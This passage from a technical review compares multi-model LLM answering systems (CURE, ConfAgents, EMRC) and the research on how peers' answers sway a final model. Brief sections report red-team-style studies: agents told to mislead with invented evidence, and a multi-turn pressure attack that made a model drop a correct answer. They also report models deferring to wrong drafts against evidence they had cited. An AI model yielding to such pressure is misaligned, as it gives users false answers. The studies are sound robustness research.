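CURE makes two calls for an accepted question and four for an escalated one, for an average of 2.4 to 2.6 calls per question. The evaluation has none of the controls described earlier: a random gate, a plain vote in place of the final reasoner, or self-consistency with about the same number of calls, which would be two or three samples from Qwen. (The vote would have to include an answer from Qwen, because the two peers alone would tie whenever they disagreed.) The evaluation also lacks a run in which all three models answer every question, which would show whether the gate protects right answers or only saves money.

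One test in the ablation study had Qwen reason step by step about every question without help from other models. That lowered accuracy on every dataset, to 68.0% on MedQA, 66.1% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA. Elshaer and Rashed conclude that such reasoning works best when other models contribute. But in CURE, Qwen reasons only about the questions it is unsure of. A fairer test would have it reason about those same questions with and without the other models' answers.

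Having the primary model reason more can improve accuracy far more than CURE reportedly did. *SynapseRoute* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that can either answer directly or "think" first, writing out a long chain of reasoning as it was trained to do. On 1,273 medical questions, mostly from US and Spanish licensing exams, it scored 57.7% when answering directly and 82.7% when thinking. The paper's figures imply that thinking corrected wrong answers on 34.7% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 9.7%.

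Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to decide from the question alone whether the model should think. This raised accuracy to 83.9%, only 15 more correct answers than thinking every time, but it used 40% fewer tokens. It often avoided errors on short factual questions. For instance, when asked about "mandibular molar", the model generated reasoning about whether the question concerned humans.

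CURE couldn't use this option. The paper praises Qwen's ability to switch between the two modes, but the version it cites supports only the non-thinking mode, according to its download page. That version is also much better at answering directly than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so thinking would probably add less than 25 points to its score.

An institution that can run CURE's three models could also run a single model already trained on medicine. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, scored 86.2% on MedQA with extra computation at answer time. That is 12 points higher than CURE's score.

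### Two other designs

Two more medical systems make different choices at each stage. *ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate gate and gives the peers reference material to consult. EMRC, introduced in *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), has no gate and concentrates on choosing the peers.

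| | CURE | ConfAgents | EMRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | "Sure" or "Not Sure" | Number of options still plausible | None |
| Peers | Two fixed models | One model in several specialist roles | Four of 13 models, chosen for each question |
| Input to the final step | Two letters | Reports with evidence | Revised answers, confidence scores and criticisms |

### ConfAgents

The gate in ConfAgents uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The primary model gives each option a probability *p*. The system then takes similar questions with known answers and computes a score, 1 − *p*, for the right answer to each. A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. The system sets a cutoff *τ* so that about 95% of these scores fall at or below it. For the new question, it keeps every option whose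 score is at most *τ*. If one option remains, the system accepts it, and if several remain, it escalates.

With 99 known questions, the cutoff is the 95th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. In the earlier example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.55, chlamydia 0.30, syphilis 0.10 and lupus 0.05. Tuberculosis and chlamydia both remain, so the question goes to the panel.

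Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over all questions, including those that don't pass the gate. If half of the questions pass and they include all of the permitted 5% of misses, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. The usual proof also requires that the known questions and the new one be drawn from the same source in the same way. ConfAgents picks known questions for their similarity to the new one, which breaks that condition, so its 95% is a target rather than a guarantee.

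After escalation, the primary model names the medical specialties relevant to the remaining options, and the system creates an assistant for each. The same language model plays all these roles. Each assistant breaks its task into smaller questions, searches the Merck Manual (a standard medical reference), writes a report and gives a judgement. It can repeat this up to three times if the judgement is still unclear. The primary model then reads the reports and decides.

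Zhao and colleagues tested the system on small samples of normal and hard questions. These are the MedQA results with DeepSeek-V3 in every role:

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 65.7% | 6.7 |
| Self-consistency, three samples | 69.1% | 23.6 |
| ConfAgents with one round of searching | 65.5% | 10.8 |
| ConfAgents with an ordinary confidence threshold | 67.8% | 109.9 |
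| ConfAgents | 75.7% | 65.7 |
| ConfAgents, every question escalated | 76.5% | 193.3 |

Escalating every question was 0.8 points more accurate than using the gate, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the gate cut the time by two thirds. The system's gain in accuracy depended on repeated searching, since with one round it did no better than a single answer.

The gate in ConfAgents seems to have selected questions better than random selection would. Judging by token use, it escalated roughly a third of them. Escalating a random third would have brought about a third of the available 10.8-point gain, for an accuracy of around 69%. The ordinary threshold seems to have escalated over half of the questions and scored 67.8%, while escalating the same number at random would have given about 72%. These estimates are rough because the standard errors in the table are 3 to 4 points.

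With GPT-4o, ConfAgents raised MedQA accuracy from 56.8% to 80.2%. Putting two example questions in the prompt achieved most of that gain, raising GPT-4o alone to 72.4% without making it slower. ColaCare, another multi-agent system, scored 79.9%, practically the same as ConfAgents, but took 56.7 seconds per question compared with 9.1 for ConfAgents. So there is stronger evidence that ConfAgents is faster than other multi-agent systems than that it is more accurate.

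Fourteen evaluators, mostly from medicine and related fields, also compared ConfAgents' written answers to 16 questions with those of three other multi-agent systems, and preferred ConfAgents' answers 96% of the time. The comparison did not include answers from a single model.

Because every assistant is the same model, ConfAgents doesn't test whether different models correct each other's mistakes. The panel adds information from a book, which a single model could search without playing several roles. *Rethinking LLM Verification* describes a simpler system with no panel. When the model declines to judge an answer, the system looks up the relevant concepts in an ontology, a structured database of medical terms and their relations. This raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5% across GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

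### EMRC

EMRC starts with a table of what each model is good at. Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort 1,272 MedQA questions into nine hospital departments and three levels of difficulty. They then measured the accuracy of 13 open models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, in each category. When a new question arrives, one of these models classifies it, and the system scores every model in the pool:

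score = 0.7 × accuracy in the department + 0.3 × accuracy at that difficulty

A model with 80% accuracy in internal medicine and 70% on moderately difficult questions would score 77 on a moderately difficult internal medicine question. The four models with the highest scores form the panel.

Each of the four models gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence score, and the system combines this score with the one from the table. The top-ranked model then acts as judge and lists the errors it finds in all four answers, including its own. In a second round, every model reads the answers, scores and criticisms and writes a new answer. The judge reviews the new answers, and a final model merges them. The whole process takes about twelve calls per question, even for easy questions.

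Bao and colleagues illustrate the process with a 38-year-old woman who has had widespread pain for five months, probably from fibromyalgia. Asked for the best treatment, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B first chose gabapentin, while OpenThinker 32B and Phi-4 chose the right answer, paroxetine. A plain vote would have been a tie, and weighting each vote by the model's confidence and its score from the table would have favoured gabapentin by 141 to 127. The judge objected that guidelines recommend drugs like paroxetine first, and in the second round all four models chose it. The second review then found that the judge's claim was inaccurate. An inaccurate criticism had led two models to the right answer, and another one stated just as confidently could have led them away from it.

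EMRC scored 83.4% on MedQA, compared with 79.2% for OpenThinker 32B, the best single model tested. Bao and colleagues ran their ablations on two other sets: 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro and 655 questions from Israeli specialist licensing exams (NEJMQA).

| System | MMLU-Pro health | NEJMQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model reported from the pool | 68.6% | 64.4% |
| EMRC with four random models | 62.6% | 56.2% |
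| EMRC with the four best models overall | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| EMRC with one model chosen for each question | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| EMRC with four models chosen for each question | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| EMRC with five models chosen for each question | 73.1% | 71.8% |

Four randomly chosen models scored 6 to 8 points lower than the best single model, even after two rounds of answers and criticism. Choosing the models separately for each question gained 4 to 5 points over always using the same four. The table of strengths came from MedQA but also worked on the other two exams, which suggests that it captured real differences between the models. The routers in *MedRouter*, by contrast, did not beat the best single model on MedQA.

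Part of the improvement doesn't need a panel, since EMRC beat the best single model by 2.2 points on the MMLU-Pro questions and 3.2 points on NEJMQA with only one model chosen for each question. Adding the other three models gained another 3.7 and 4.3 points. The judge and the combined confidence scores also seem to matter, since removing both lowered accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions from 74.5% to 70.3%. Adding a third round lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 73.0%, partly because the models began to stray from the required answer format.

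Bao and colleagues compared settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, so the best settings look slightly better than they are. On the MMLU-Pro questions, a panel of four beat a panel of three by only eight answers. The team also didn't give any single model twelve attempts per question, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using different models and how much from the extra calls. EMRC has no gate, but its results suggest that CURE's fixed pair of peers may be a weakness, since the best models for a paediatric question may not be the best for a surgical one.

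## How do the peers' answers mislead the final reasoner?

Candidate answers can correct the final reasoner when they are right and mislead it when they are wrong. Researchers measured both effects in 2026, using worked solutions, single drafts and bare answers as the candidates.

### Reading the candidates or starting afresh

When a model reads four wrong solutions to a problem and still gives the right answer, it may have combined correct steps from them. It may also have solved the problem on its own, since the final step is a new call to a model, which sometimes succeeds without help. To measure what the candidate solutions contribute, a researcher has to give the same model the same extra attempt without them.

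Farmanfarmaian (August 2026) made this comparison in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 60 problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The model first wrote many solutions to each problem. Farmanfarmaian used the answer key to arrange these into 472 sets of four, in which none, one, or at least two were right. The model then answered each problem again after reading the four solutions, after reading only their final answers, and after reading neither.

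| Right candidates out of four | Reads the solutions | Reads only the answers | Solves afresh | Plain vote, no new call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Reading four wrong solutions lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points compared with a fresh attempt, to the 15.5% in the first row. Without that comparison, the 15.5% would look like a success, because no vote could have found those answers. Accuracy fell on problems that the model could sometimes solve. On HMMT problems with at least one right solution among 24 samples, it was 36.5% for a fresh attempt and 7.7% after reading four wrong solutions. On problems with no right sample, fresh attempts were rarely right, so accuracy could not fall much.

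When two or more candidates were right, the final reasoner scored 29 points higher after reading them than a fresh attempt did. A plain vote scored another 7 points higher without a further model call, although that difference could be due to chance. The final reasoner looks most useful when exactly one candidate is right, because a vote then usually fails. In those cases, it averaged 24 points more than a fresh attempt, but the planned test, which counts how many problems each method did better on, couldn't rule out chance.

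Whether reading the candidates reduces errors overall depends on how often they are all wrong. If every question had either no right candidate or at least two, the figures in the table imply that reading them would reduce errors unless more than about 70% of questions had none. Farmanfarmaian chose how many sets of each kind to build, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often all the candidates are wrong in practice.

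The evidence is narrow. When all four candidates were wrong, the two methods differed on only about 20 problems, and the result barely passed its significance threshold (p = 0.0236 against 0.025). The candidates were also the model's own samples, cut off at their first answer, rather than full solutions from different models. The main results held when Farmanfarmaian generated new responses and scored the last answer in each instead of the first, but the advantage of reading whole solutions over reading only answers shrank to 0.8 points when two or more candidates were right.

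### Losing an answer the model could get right

In the mathematics experiment, the model could check the candidates only against its own work. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (September 2026), Gong, Zhang and colleagues gave the final reasoner all the evidence it needed. GPT-4o mini wrote a draft answer with its reasoning, and a second model read the draft together with the relevant passages or database description and gave the final answer. The study tested five models as the final reasoner, using 750 questions from five benchmarks. Four benchmarks tested reading and multi-step questions, and the fifth, BIRD, tested writing database queries.

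The researchers ran each final reasoner three times without the draft. If it was right at least twice, they counted the question as one it could answer alone. There were 2,667 such cases across the five models, and the models got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. The worst result was for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, where it got 24 of 75 such questions (32%) wrong.

The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong draft because it also counts the questions where the draft was right. About 90% of the harmful revisions followed a wrong draft. In a later test that used only wrong drafts, GPT-4o mini lost 17 of 64 right answers (27%) on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions.

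The drafts repaired answers too. These totals, added up from the paper's results on four of the five benchmarks, show who benefited:

| Final reasoner | Right without the draft | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 74 of 269 | 43 of 361 | +4.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 72 of 242 | 50 of 388 | +3.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 27 of 175 | 76 of 455 | −7.8 points |
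| GLM-5 | 77% | 12 of 147 | 54 of 483 | −6.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 79% | 17 of 133 | 51 of 497 | −5.4 points |

GPT-4o mini's drafts were right on about 56% of these questions. They helped the two least accurate final reasoners and hurt the other three, which is consistent with the break-even formula from earlier. As a final reasoner, GPT-4o mini corrected 27.5% of its wrong answers and changed 11.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, so drafts help it when its own accuracy is below 70%. For Qwen3.6-plus, the break-even accuracy is 55%, far below the 79% it reaches alone. A strong primary model that makes the final decision after consulting weaker peers is in the same position.

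Even a wrong draft can contain something useful. Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 wrong drafts for one set of multi-step questions. These lowered the final reasoner's accuracy by 23 points on the 18 questions it could answer alone, but raised it by 19 points on the 69 it couldn't. In 86% of the cases that improved, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, even though its conclusion was wrong. People hope a final reasoner will recombine material from drafts in this way, and here it happened on questions the reasoner couldn't answer alone.

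Each final reasoner in this study read only one draft, and the evidence always contained the answer. The rate of harmful revisions could be different with incomplete evidence.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, June 2026) tested how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters respond to a group's answers. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, and answered each one again after reading short statements from six invented peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)". In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong one. In the baseline condition, three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong option.

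| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

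Peers who all gave a wrong answer raised harmful revision by 47 points compared with a split group, while peers who all gave the right answer raised beneficial revision by only 19 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that peer agreement misleads models much more easily than it corrects them.

The four models responded to their peers very differently, so their averages are a poor guide to how another model would respond. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B rarely changed its answer, so it was hard to mislead and nearly impossible to correct. Mistral-7B gave up half of its right answers even when its peers were split.

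Some of the asymmetry also comes from the design. In the split group, the right answer has three votes and no other option has more than one, so those peers have already produced many beneficial revisions before the comparison starts. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer than the two increases. Qu and colleagues also note that they measured harmful revision on questions a model had answered correctly and beneficial revision on questions it had missed. The missed questions are probably harder, which limits how much any peer can help. The peers also gave only a letter, without reasons, which may be enough to raise doubt about a right answer but not to show why a wrong one is wrong.

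Results from a setting closer to a real panel suggest the opposite. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answers, 37% of the answers changed. Without this control, they would have attributed many of those changes to the peers' influence. Of the answers that had stayed the same, 29% switched to a peer's answer once the copy saw the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

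Hao and colleagues then compared beneficial and harmful switches at equal levels of peer support for the model's original answer. They counted wrong original answers only when at least one peer had the right answer. Models switched from wrong to right in 33% of cases and from right to wrong in 24%, so language models are not generally easier to mislead than to correct. The relative rates depend on the model, the number of peers that are right and the experiment's baseline.

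Reading one another's reasoning did not make the copies' majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. The vote scored 77.35% over all 4,900 questions in both cases, and reconsidering alone used far fewer tokens.

### Copying, long context and deference

The best-supported explanation for the losses is that the final reasoner copies wrong answers. Gong and colleagues found that 77 of 82 harmful revisions (94%) ended on the wrong answer in the draft. When Farmanfarmaian gave a model four wrong candidate answers to AIME problems, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched one of the candidates. But 37.1% matched even when the model had not seen the candidates, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes, so copying can explain only the excess over that level.

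Two experiments changed the answers shown to the model and measured the effect on its output. Farmanfarmaian moved each candidate's final answer into a separate field and replaced it with a different wrong value, which made the model 6.8 points more likely to give that value. Hiding the field didn't improve accuracy, though the answer often remained visible earlier in the solution. Gong and colleagues rewrote whole drafts to argue for the opposite conclusion. On HotpotQA questions where the original draft was right, accuracy was 96% with that draft, 91% with no draft and 57% with the rewritten one.

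Changing only the answer line and at most one sentence of the draft was enough to spoil 12 of 48 right answers from GPT-4o mini on one set of multi-step questions. On database queries, the same kind of change spoiled at most one answer per model, perhaps because a query has to fit the structure of the database.

Prompt length and distraction may also matter. Four solutions made the prompt about 18,700 tokens long, compared with 220 for the problem alone. To separate length from content, Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong candidates with similarly long solutions to other problems. Accuracy was 12.7% with these unrelated solutions, 17.3% with the real wrong candidates and 29.1% for a fresh attempt. The unrelated solutions therefore reduced accuracy at least as much as the relevant wrong ones, within the margin of error. Copying also continued, with 104 of the 192 wrong answers matching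 an answer from one of the unrelated solutions.

The two effects may be linked because seeing candidate solutions leads the model to do less work itself. After reading four wrong solutions, it wrote an average of 1,737 tokens, compared with 8,310 for a fresh attempt. The experiment did not test whether forcing it to write more would help. Long prompts can't be the only cause, because the six one-line statements that Qu and colleagues used still overturned most right answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, models changed 25% of their answers, fewer than in any condition where the peers named an option.

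Deference to the source has much weaker support. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same wrong HotpotQA drafts under different labels:

| Label on the draft | Right answers lost, of 64 |
| --- | --- |
| From a teammate | 17 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 |
| No source given | 18 |
| From a teammate, with a note that the evidence takes precedence | 16 |
| No draft shown | 1 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 lost fewer answers, but again the label made no detectable difference. Titles had a small effect in the experiment with six peers, where giving one peer a title such as "team leader" or "senior expert" raised harmful revision in split groups from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision.

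Two further controls are relevant to gated systems, where the primary model may have answered before it becomes the final reasoner. One tested whether the draft influences the model only because the model reads it first. The final reasoner answered from the evidence before seeing the draft, but wrong drafts still led it to abandon right answers. The other tested whether a second attempt changes answers by itself, as it did for GPT-4o in the study by Hao and colleagues. The comparison group went through the same review with a placeholder instead of the draft. On HotpotQA questions with wrong drafts, three models together lost 47 right answers and gained 5 relative to that group. Both groups made the same second attempt, so it can't explain the difference.

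The wording of the prompt could plausibly encourage copying. Elshaer and Rashed describe CURE's prompt as presenting the candidates as potentially correct, but none of these experiments compared such wording with neutral wording. BIRD had the highest rate of harmful revision even though its prompt warned that the draft might be wrong and asked the model to correct it if needed, so favourable wording isn't necessary for the effect.

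Peers with wrong answers can mislead the final reasoner more often when they show their reasoning. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no explanation, and in 87% when the peer added a plausible but false one. The explanation raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, these rates don't apply to ordinary questions, but the increase appeared in all three models. CURE passes on only the peers' answer letters, which avoids this risk but also gives the final reasoner no reasoning to check.

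### Why escalated questions are the most exposed

A model is easiest to sway on questions where it can't check the answer itself, and a gate selects for such questions. Hussain and Nielbo measured this with 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters (*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, 2026). Each model answered alone, then again after reading that its peers had all chosen a different answer.

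| Benchmark | Right answers lost to one wrong peer | Right answers lost to four wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by unanimous right peers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.5% | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, no options) | 42.5% | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Within MMLU, models also tended to follow wrong peers more in subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 subjects. More accurate models kept more of their right answers, but larger ones did not. Some of the lost answers had been lucky guesses. But even when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that had survived one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 15% of them on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

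The last column of the table is just as important. On difficult questions, models accept right answers more readily too. A final reasoner that can't check the candidates takes on the accuracy of its peers, for better or worse, and the peers are also likely to be less accurate on questions that the gate escalates. In the GPT-4o experiment, 49% of the stable wrong answers had no right answer among the other four copies, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. (A panel of different models should do somewhat better than copies of one.)

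Hao and colleagues also controlled how many peers were right. With four peers, GPT-4o's accuracy as the final reasoner was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. These figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that the peers make independent errors and that four right peers have the same effect as three. If each peer is 80% accurate, as it might be over a whole benchmark, the final reasoner scores about 83%. If each is 40% accurate on the escalated questions, it scores about 43%. The primary model in the earlier worked example got 52% of its escalated questions right alone, so consulting this panel would lower its accuracy on them.

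The danger is therefore easy to miss in an average over all questions. The peers answer most questions on an unfiltered benchmark correctly, but the gate will mostly send the final reasoner questions that they get wrong.

### Reasoning step by step, and warning the model

Qu and colleagues tried two common remedies on their four models. One had the model reason step by step before each answer, and the other added a round for it to reflect on the conversation and, if it chose, revise its answer again.

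| Remedy | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both remedies, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, made the models more likely to keep their original answers but no better at judging when to change them. With step-by-step reasoning, a model that had argued for a wrong answer in the first round tended to keep it, even when all six peers had the right one. Reflection often returned the model to its original answer, reversing 48% of the harmful revisions but also 30% of the beneficial ones.

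Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five prompts that required an immediate answer. The best-performing prompt from earlier research, also a form of reflection, preserved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of corrections. They wrote another prompt to avoid favouring either side, which asked the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It preserved 4.9 points and lost 10.7. Within the exchange, a confident wrong peer looks the same as a confident right one, so an instruction to be sceptical applies to both.

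Reasoning before answering worked better when it gave the model an independent check. On 20 MMLU subjects in mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, it changed neither. It also failed to improve the trade-off between the two on GPQA, where the models averaged only 37% accuracy and their derivations were often wrong. Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects after they had seen part of this pattern, so the result needs confirming on new data. They suggest that looking up a source would work more widely than reasoning does, but did not test this.

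Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help in the study with drafts and evidence. Gong and colleagues give two different accounts of the HotpotQA results. In the main text, two of four models improved slightly and two got worse. In the appendix, three barely changed, and GPT-5.4's rate of harmful revision rose from 15% to 32%. On a harder set, Kimi K2.6's rate fell from 93% to 56%, but each figure is based on fewer than 20 questions. Reasoning worked much better against errors the researchers had planted, cutting DeepSeek V3.2's rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9%. Ordinary mistakes may be harder for a model to spot because they are the kind it would make itself.

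The written reasoning shows that a model can find the evidence and still not use it. One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek V3.2 answered Richter when it worked alone. After reading a draft that gave Wang as the answer, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks" him, then followed it "for consistency". In 60 such cases from DeepSeek and Kimi, the models nearly always cited the relevant evidence before giving the wrong answer.

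Warning the model that the draft might contain errors brought small gains, and pointing to the actual error brought larger ones. Pointing to an invented error didn't help, so the benefit came from the information about the actual error. A system could provide that information only if it had already identified which draft was wrong.

Adding a dissenter helps only if the dissenter is right. When one peer was right and the others all agreed on a wrong answer, the share of lost answers on MMLU fell from 22.8% to 15.3%, compared with when every peer was wrong. A "devil's advocate" that gave a different wrong answer had no clear effect.

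### When removing a suspect answer pays

A system could instead remove candidates that look wrong before the final reasoner sees them. This requires a detector, and its precision, the share of flagged candidates that really are wrong, decides whether removal helps. Suppose that removing a wrong draft raises accuracy by *g* points and removing a right one lowers it by *l* points. Removal then pays if

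precision > *l* / (*l* + *g*)

On BIRD, Gong and colleagues found that removing a wrong draft gained 10.9 points and removing a right one lost 20.7, so removing drafts helps only if more than 66% of those removed are wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-step set, the gain was only 1.7 points and the loss was 25.4, which raises the requirement to 94%.

The detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro. On BIRD, where 61% of drafts were wrong, 92% of the drafts it flagged were wrong, and removing them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where only 13% of drafts were wrong, just 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. Detection is hardest where the peers are usually right, because the right answers it could flag by mistake far outnumber the wrong ones.

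Having a different model answer the flagged questions without seeing the draft worked better, reaching 49.3% on BIRD and 76.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The new model could come from the same developer. GPT-4.1 mini, about as accurate as GPT-4o mini on its own, recovered 17 points on the BIRD questions with wrong drafts. Most of the variation in recovery between replacement models followed their accuracy when working alone.

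### Stronger models and reasoning models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. In the few tests on stronger models, the effect is smaller but still present. Farmanfarmaian repeated the mathematics experiment with a version of the same 4B model trained to reason at length. This model was right so often that only three problems had four wrong candidates, too few to tell whether reading them still did harm. When two or more candidates were right, a plain vote scored 98.0% and the final reasoner scored 96.0%.

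*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that reasoning halved the rate at which models followed a wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared two modes of DeepSeek on a logic puzzle about choosing cards. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% without peer messages to 32.0% with them in chat mode, and from zero to 11.7% in reasoning mode. But on a reworded puzzle with the same logic, most of the agreement in reasoning mode was on wrong answers, so its success on the original may partly reflect skill at that particular puzzle.

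Peers also misled the commercial models from 2025. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents argued for a false answer with invented evidence. Of the questions each model had answered correctly alone, GPT-5 then got 27% wrong, Claude 4 Sonnet 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. These peers were instructed to mislead, so the rates are probably higher than ordinary mistakes would cause.

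Disagreement without any argument is sometimes enough to make a model change a correct answer. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet. The user then said that most people disagreed, without offering another answer, and the model switched to Venus.

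## How should the answers be combined?

Wrong candidates can mislead a final reasoner, so it should be compared with simpler ways of combining answers. A plain vote counts only the answers, so persuasive explanations for wrong answers don't affect the result. However, it always rejects a right answer that only a minority gave.

### Five rules, one question

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a word problem to show how a majority can go wrong. Kate is buying pizza for six friends, who will each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. The friends need 36 slices of cheese and 24 of pepperoni, so Kate should buy three pizzas of each kind, or six in total. One of the models in the paper counted Kate as a seventh eater.

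Suppose models A and B both make that mistake and answer 8, while model C answers 6. A plurality vote returns the most common answer, which is 8.

An accuracy-weighted vote gives more weight to the answers of more accurate models. If only two answers are possible and the models err independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With A and B at 70% and C at 90%, the weights are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, so C outweighs A and B together and the system returns 6. With C at 80%, its weight is only 1.39 and the system returns 8. With three models and two possible answers, weights help only if they change from question to question, like EMRC's scores for each hospital department. If the weights are fixed and one model outweighs the other two together, the system always returns that model's answer and could skip the others. Otherwise, the result is the same as a plain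 vote.

A judge reads the candidates and returns one of them unchanged. It will pick 6 if it detects that Kate isn't eating. A synthesiser also reads the candidates but writes a new answer, which might be 6, 8 or a compromise of 7 that no model gave. A system can also compare the solutions step by step to find where they diverge. Here they diverge on how many people are eating, so the judge only has to choose between six and seven people.

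| Rule | C alone is right (8, 8, 6) | C alone is wrong (6, 6, 8) | All are wrong (8, 8, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality vote | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | Right if C outweighs A and B | Wrong if C outweighs A and B | Wrong |
| Judge | Can be right | Can be wrong | Wrong |
| Synthesis | Can be right | Can be wrong | Can be right |
| Checking the divergence | Can be right | Can be wrong | Wrong |

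Any rule that can correctly choose C's answer over A's and B's in the first case can also wrongly do so in the second. Whether the rule beats a plain vote depends on how often each case occurs and how well it tells them apart.

### When does a diverse panel beat copies of the best model?

The selection-bottleneck model, which Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev proposed in *When Agents Disagree* (March 2026), makes the answer depend on how well the system picks among the candidates. Let *M* be the average quality of the candidates and *O* the quality of the result if the system always picked the best one. The selector's quality *s* runs from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the output is

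*Q* = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

If the best single model has quality *B*, the panel beats it when *s* is above

*s** = (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

Suppose the best model is 80% accurate, two others are 70% accurate, and at least one of the three is right on 90% of questions. Then *M* is 73.3%, *O* is 90% and the threshold is 0.40. A vote that scores 78% has a selector quality of 0.28, so this panel would do worse than its best member, but it would do better with a judge that scores 83%, which has a selector quality of 0.58. If all three models were equally accurate, the threshold would be zero, and any selection better than chance would help.

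The formula describes a result more than it predicts one. Because *s* is defined from the quality of the output, "*s* exceeds the threshold" just means that the panel beat the best model. The formula is still useful because it shows that the threshold rises when members are weak, which lowers *M*, or when they fail together, which lowers *O*.

Using several copies of a model often improves accuracy, as the gains from self-consistency on grade-school maths showed. The one substantial assumption in the calculation is that it doesn't, because the copies' answers are too similar for selection to matter. If voting over copies of the best model in the example reached 84%, a mixed panel would need a selector quality of 0.64 rather than 0.40 to beat them.

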